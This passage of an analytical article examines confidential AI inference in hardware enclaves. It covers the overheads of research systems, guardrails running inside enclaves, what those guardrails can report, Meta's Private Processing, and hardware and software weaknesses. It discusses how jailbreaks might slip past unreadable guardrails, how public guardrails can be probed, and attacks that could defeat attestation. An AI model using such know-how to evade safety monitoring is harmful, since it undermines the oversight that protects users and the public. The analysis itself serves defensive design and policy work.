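Step 2 protects the provider, because someone who copies the stored weights can't use them without the key. Anthropic's announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, lists the security of model weights as one of two main reasons for adopting the technology. In a simpler version of the design, the service provider decrypts the prompt before passing it to the enclave. That version protects the weights but not the conversation, so a service advertised as "confidential inference" may not be private for its users.

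A client that skips step 3 endangers only its user's privacy. The enclave's program can still add the marker that opens the assistant's turn, reject prefills and pick every token, no matter how the user has altered the client.

### The Stanford protocol and its overhead

Biderman, Narayan and Ré tested a protocol of this kind at Stanford, using an Nvidia H100 graphics card and an AMD processor (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). The client and the enclave agree on a fresh key for each session, and the client checks attestations from both the processor and the card. The two sides then encrypt, sign and number every message so that nobody else can read, alter or replay it.

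Attestation adds 2 to 6 seconds at the start of a chat, and encrypting the messages adds milliseconds. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from encrypting the data that moves between the processor and the graphics card. This encryption slows larger models less because they spend more of their time computing. Averaged over different loads, the secure version handled 22% fewer requests per second with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3% fewer with a 32-billion-parameter one.

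The overhead grew significantly when the card processed 32 or more requests together. Biderman and colleagues consider batches that large unusual for chat, though a busy commercial service might well use them. Their demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which uses closed-source software in the virtual machine, so users would have had to trust Microsoft as well as AMD and Nvidia. The prototype is unaudited and has no safety filter.

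### Confidential Prompting: hiding the prompt from the model's own software

In the designs above, the provider's model software sits inside the enclave and can read every user's text. Li, Gim and Zhong (2024), in *Confidential Prompting*, try to protect prompts from that software too. They keep each user's prompt in its own small process, a program that the operating system keeps apart from the others, and a shared process generates tokens for everyone. Giving each user a separate copy of the model would also protect prompts, but a 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 gigabytes, so a card with 80 gigabytes of memory could serve only three users at once.

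This division is possible because of how attention works. To produce the next token, each layer of the model takes a weighted average of values stored for the earlier tokens. Suppose there are three earlier tokens:

| Token | Held by | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt token | User's process | 1 | 10 |
| Second prompt token | User's process | 3 | 2 |
| First reply token | Shared process | 4 | 8 |

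The full average is (1 × 10 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 8) / 8 = 6. The user's process sends only its total weight, 4, and its own average, (10 + 6) / 4 = 4. The shared process combines these with its own figures and gets (4 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 8 = 6. This equals the full average exactly, although the shared process never received the two prompt tokens' values. In a real model, each value is a long list of numbers, and the exchange happens at every layer.

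In the August 2025 version, the user's process loaded the model's weights to process the prompt and later sampled each token of the reply. A dishonest user might therefore have tried to smuggle the weights out. To prevent this, a trusted program called the Process Controller cut the user's process off from the network, leaving a single channel for output tokens. The controller compared the tokens on that channel with those from the shared process before forwarding them.

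Li, Gim and Zhong designed this check to protect the weights, but it might also catch a user's process that replaced a refusal with something else. To do that, the shared process would have to compute the right token itself instead of accepting the one it was sent. With random sampling, the two processes would also need the same random numbers. The latest version, Petridish, avoids the problem by sampling tokens in the shared process.

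The provider can still read the replies, so it can run an ordinary guardrail on them and suspend accounts, but it might also guess a prompt from its reply. As an extra protection, the August 2025 version can create decoy prompts with different names, dates or other personal details, and the model answers all of them. Because these decoys change only the personal details, a harmful request would probably look harmful in every copy, whereas LatticeGen's decoys might hide a harmful topic.

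With eight users, seven decoys added about 8% to the time per token. The division between processes adds much more. The divided system was up to five times faster than separate copies of the model, but still far slower than a shared model without this protection. In a test with 32 users, switching off the graphics card's confidential mode cut the time by about two-thirds. The researchers expect newer cards to reduce this slowdown.

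### Talaria: hiding the reply as well

Talaria, a system by Huang and colleagues, picks tokens inside an enclave and uses an ordinary graphics card outside it to do the heavy multiplications on masked numbers.

Suppose the enclave needs to multiply 12 by a secret weight of 4. In advance, it sends the card 5 and gets back 20. It then multiplies the 5 by a secret number, say 3, to make a mask of 15. It sends 12 + 15 = 27, receives 108 and subtracts 3 × 20 = 60, which leaves 48, or 12 × 4. The card never receives the unmasked 12. The enclave could work out the weight here by dividing 20 by 5, but Talaria sends too few numbers in advance to solve for a real model's weights. An attack recovered more than 97.5% of tokens without masking and an average of 1.34% with it.

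Unlike Confidential Prompting, Talaria doesn't let the provider run a guardrail on the reply outside the enclave, so the guardrail would have to run inside. Nothing in the design prevents this, since the provider chooses the enclave's program and the client only decides whether to trust that program.

### A guardrail inside the enclave

A guardrail in an enclave reads unencrypted text, so existing guardrails work without the approximations that HE-Guardrail needs. It can check finished replies and whole conversations, and stop the model as soon as it detects harm. It can still make the same mistakes as it would outside an enclave.

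Attestation can also show users that the guardrail ran. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for developers who want to prove this about their AI agents. A public program containing the guardrail runs in the enclave and passes messages between the user and the developer's private agent. If the user's input is x and the response is r, the hardware signs a document containing

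measurement of the program, and Hash(x, r)

The measurement shows which guardrail was running, and the hash links the document to this exchange. Verification caught every simulated attack, including ten changes to the guardrail's code and a hundred changes to the response. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that zero-knowledge proofs can give a similar guarantee about which model produced an output, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

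The system added 34% to response times on average, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one. These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead of running a whole model in an enclave, because Jin and colleagues called their models through outside services. Those services and the agent's developer could also read the text, so this design provides proof without keeping the text private.

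The proof also doesn't show that a reply is safe. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. Users can verify the guardrail only if it is public, which lets an attacker test attacks on a copy. A provider could keep the classifier's weights secret and publish only the program around it. Users wouldn't know exactly what the classifier blocks, but they could check that its verdicts never leave the enclave.

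### What the guardrail could report

A provider has to decide what, if anything, the enclave tells it about blocked requests. The table sets out four possibilities.

| Information that leaves the enclave | What the provider can do | Cost to users' privacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Block requests inside the enclave, without learning of the attempts | None |
| Totals for all users together | Notice that a type of attack is spreading | Small, if the groups are large |
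| A flag on an account after repeated blocks | Suspend the account | The provider learns that someone probably made forbidden requests |
| The text that triggered the guardrail | Have a person review it | Someone may read harmless conversations that the guardrail misjudged |

In August 2026, Meta described a WhatsApp scam detector that runs entirely on the user's phone (Meta, 2026). Confidential virtual machines compute usage totals, so Meta can learn how the detector performs without reading messages. A chat service could count blocked jailbreaks in much the same way, but the totals wouldn't identify which account to suspend.

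Flagging accounts allows more enforcement, and requiring several alarms before flagging an account makes it less intrusive. At Llama Guard's error rate in the HE-Guardrail tests, someone who sends 100 harmless prompts will probably cause at least one false alarm, but the chance of causing five or more is about 4%, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in 50,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent, but a nurse who often asks about overdoses could trigger the same mistake many times a week.

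Someone also has to keep the count, which requires a record that outlasts the conversation and a link to an account. Both weaken a promise to retain nothing.

Whichever option the provider chooses, attestation makes later changes to the program detectable. If the provider adds code that sends out flagged text, the measurement changes. This protects users only if somebody examines the new version and the users' software rejects programs that nobody has been able to inspect.

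### Private AI services in use

Meta runs the best documented of these services. It announced the system in April 2025 in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), and first used it to summarise messages and suggest wording. In May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which extends the system to whole conversations with its chatbot.

Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes several protections beyond those in the Stanford protocol. The user's device sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the device's IP address from Meta. Before sending any text, the device checks the enclave's measurement against a public log that Cloudflare maintains. The enclave loses access to the messages when the session ends.

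The white paper says some models in the system classify their inputs, but it doesn't specify what they detect. Meta designed the system so that the company can't infer the classification results, even from the amount of data moving between parts of the system. Otherwise, an operator might identify blocked requests because they produce less traffic.

Other documents indicate that the system filters for safety. The security firm NCC Group (2025) audited the message summary feature, including the instructions for its "Output Guard" language models, which presumably check a summary before the user sees it. Meta also said that guardrails in Incognito Chat would refuse harmful or illegal requests, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*.

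Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, describe refusals by the model and separate classifiers such as Llama Guard 2, all inside the enclave. Their source for the classifiers is a Meta post about Llama 3, an older model than Muse Spark, which Incognito Chat launched with, so the current filters may differ. They add that Meta temporarily blocks users who repeatedly try to get around the safeguards, and argue that this could happen inside the enclave. However, an enclave that forgets each session couldn't extend a block to the next one unless something outside it kept a record.

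A person at Meta can review a conversation only if the user reports it. This helps someone who receives a dangerous answer, but people who jailbreak the model on purpose have no reason to report themselves.

Other companies sell the components to businesses. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes Model Vault Encrypted, which runs a model in a confidential virtual machine and uses an Intel service to check the attestation. Google Cloud offers software that encrypts prompts between an app and an attested server. Both companies' descriptions focus on confidentiality. A business that runs its own model server with Google's software can decide whether to add a guardrail.

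The research designs also pay more attention to privacy and the theft of weights than to misuse:

| System | Text the operator can read | Checks described |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | None, if only the enclave can decrypt it | No safety filter |
| Biderman and colleagues | None | No safety filter |
| Li, Gim and Zhong | Replies | Output check to protect the weights |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Restrictions to protect the weights |
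| Jin and colleagues | Prompts and replies | Public guardrail in the enclave |
| Meta | None, unless the user reports a chat | Input classifiers and output guard models in the enclave |

Anthropic presents its work as research rather than a finished product. Its paper with Pattern Labs requires the enclave's program to use prompts and weights only in ways "absolutely required for inference". A guardrail that reported users' behaviour would seem to break this rule as written, so a provider that wanted one would need to state the exception openly.

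### Trust in the hardware

The provider usually owns or rents the machines that are supposed to keep it out. Meta's white paper acknowledges several gaps. AMD does not promise protection against some side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as how a program uses memory. The main memory of Nvidia's H100 GPU is unencrypted, and so are the links between GPUs when several share the work.

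Meta replies that the memory is hard to reach inside the chip's packaging and that nobody sells equipment for tapping the links. These obstacles may deter a curious employee, but they are less reassuring against a government. Christakis and Swire point to TEE.fail, an attack that places a device on the connection between a processor and its memory. Stealing the keys that sign attestations would be even more serious, because an attacker could then forge an attestation for any program.

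Anonymous routing limits the damage somewhat, because an attacker who has tampered with one server can't easily direct a chosen person's messages to it. Newer Nvidia hardware can also encrypt the links between GPUs.

Hardware attacks are a greater threat to privacy than to the guardrail. Someone attempting a jailbreak over the internet normally has no physical access to the server, so they would have to get past the guardrail with prompts, as in ordinary hosting.

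Software mistakes can be just as damaging. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta's system loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. An insider could have used those settings to run malicious code, for example to record messages, while attestation still succeeded. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them serious, and Meta fixed all eight before launch, according to Christakis and Swire. The case shows that outside audits are valuable and that a valid attestation guarantees only what the measurement covers.

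### Misuse that nobody can read

If a jailbreak gets past the guardrail, the provider has no transcript to study and may not discover that a new attack method works. It also can't warn the police about a user who plans violence. Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by eWeek, supports keeping personal questions private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for the AI's answers.

Christakis and Swire also warn that private chat could appeal to providers partly because it leaves less evidence against them. Many lawsuits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a company that can't read conversations may face less liability. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* presents the same inability as a benefit to users, since a subpoena can't force the provider to hand over their queries.

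In reply, Christakis and Swire argue that investigators still have phone data, location records and other evidence, and that the great majority of private conversations don't interest the police. They suggest judging providers by how they design their classifiers and refusals, not by how they handle individual conversations. Regulators could then inspect the design, but they would have to test the filter with their own prompts, because no record exists of how it performed on real ones.

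Providers can also look for new jailbreaks and learn from attacks on their ordinary services. When they find a new jailbreak, they can update the guardrail in every enclave at once. Under Meta's system, the new version has to appear in the public log before users' devices will accept it. If a guardrail's code is public too, attackers can study each update as soon as it appears.
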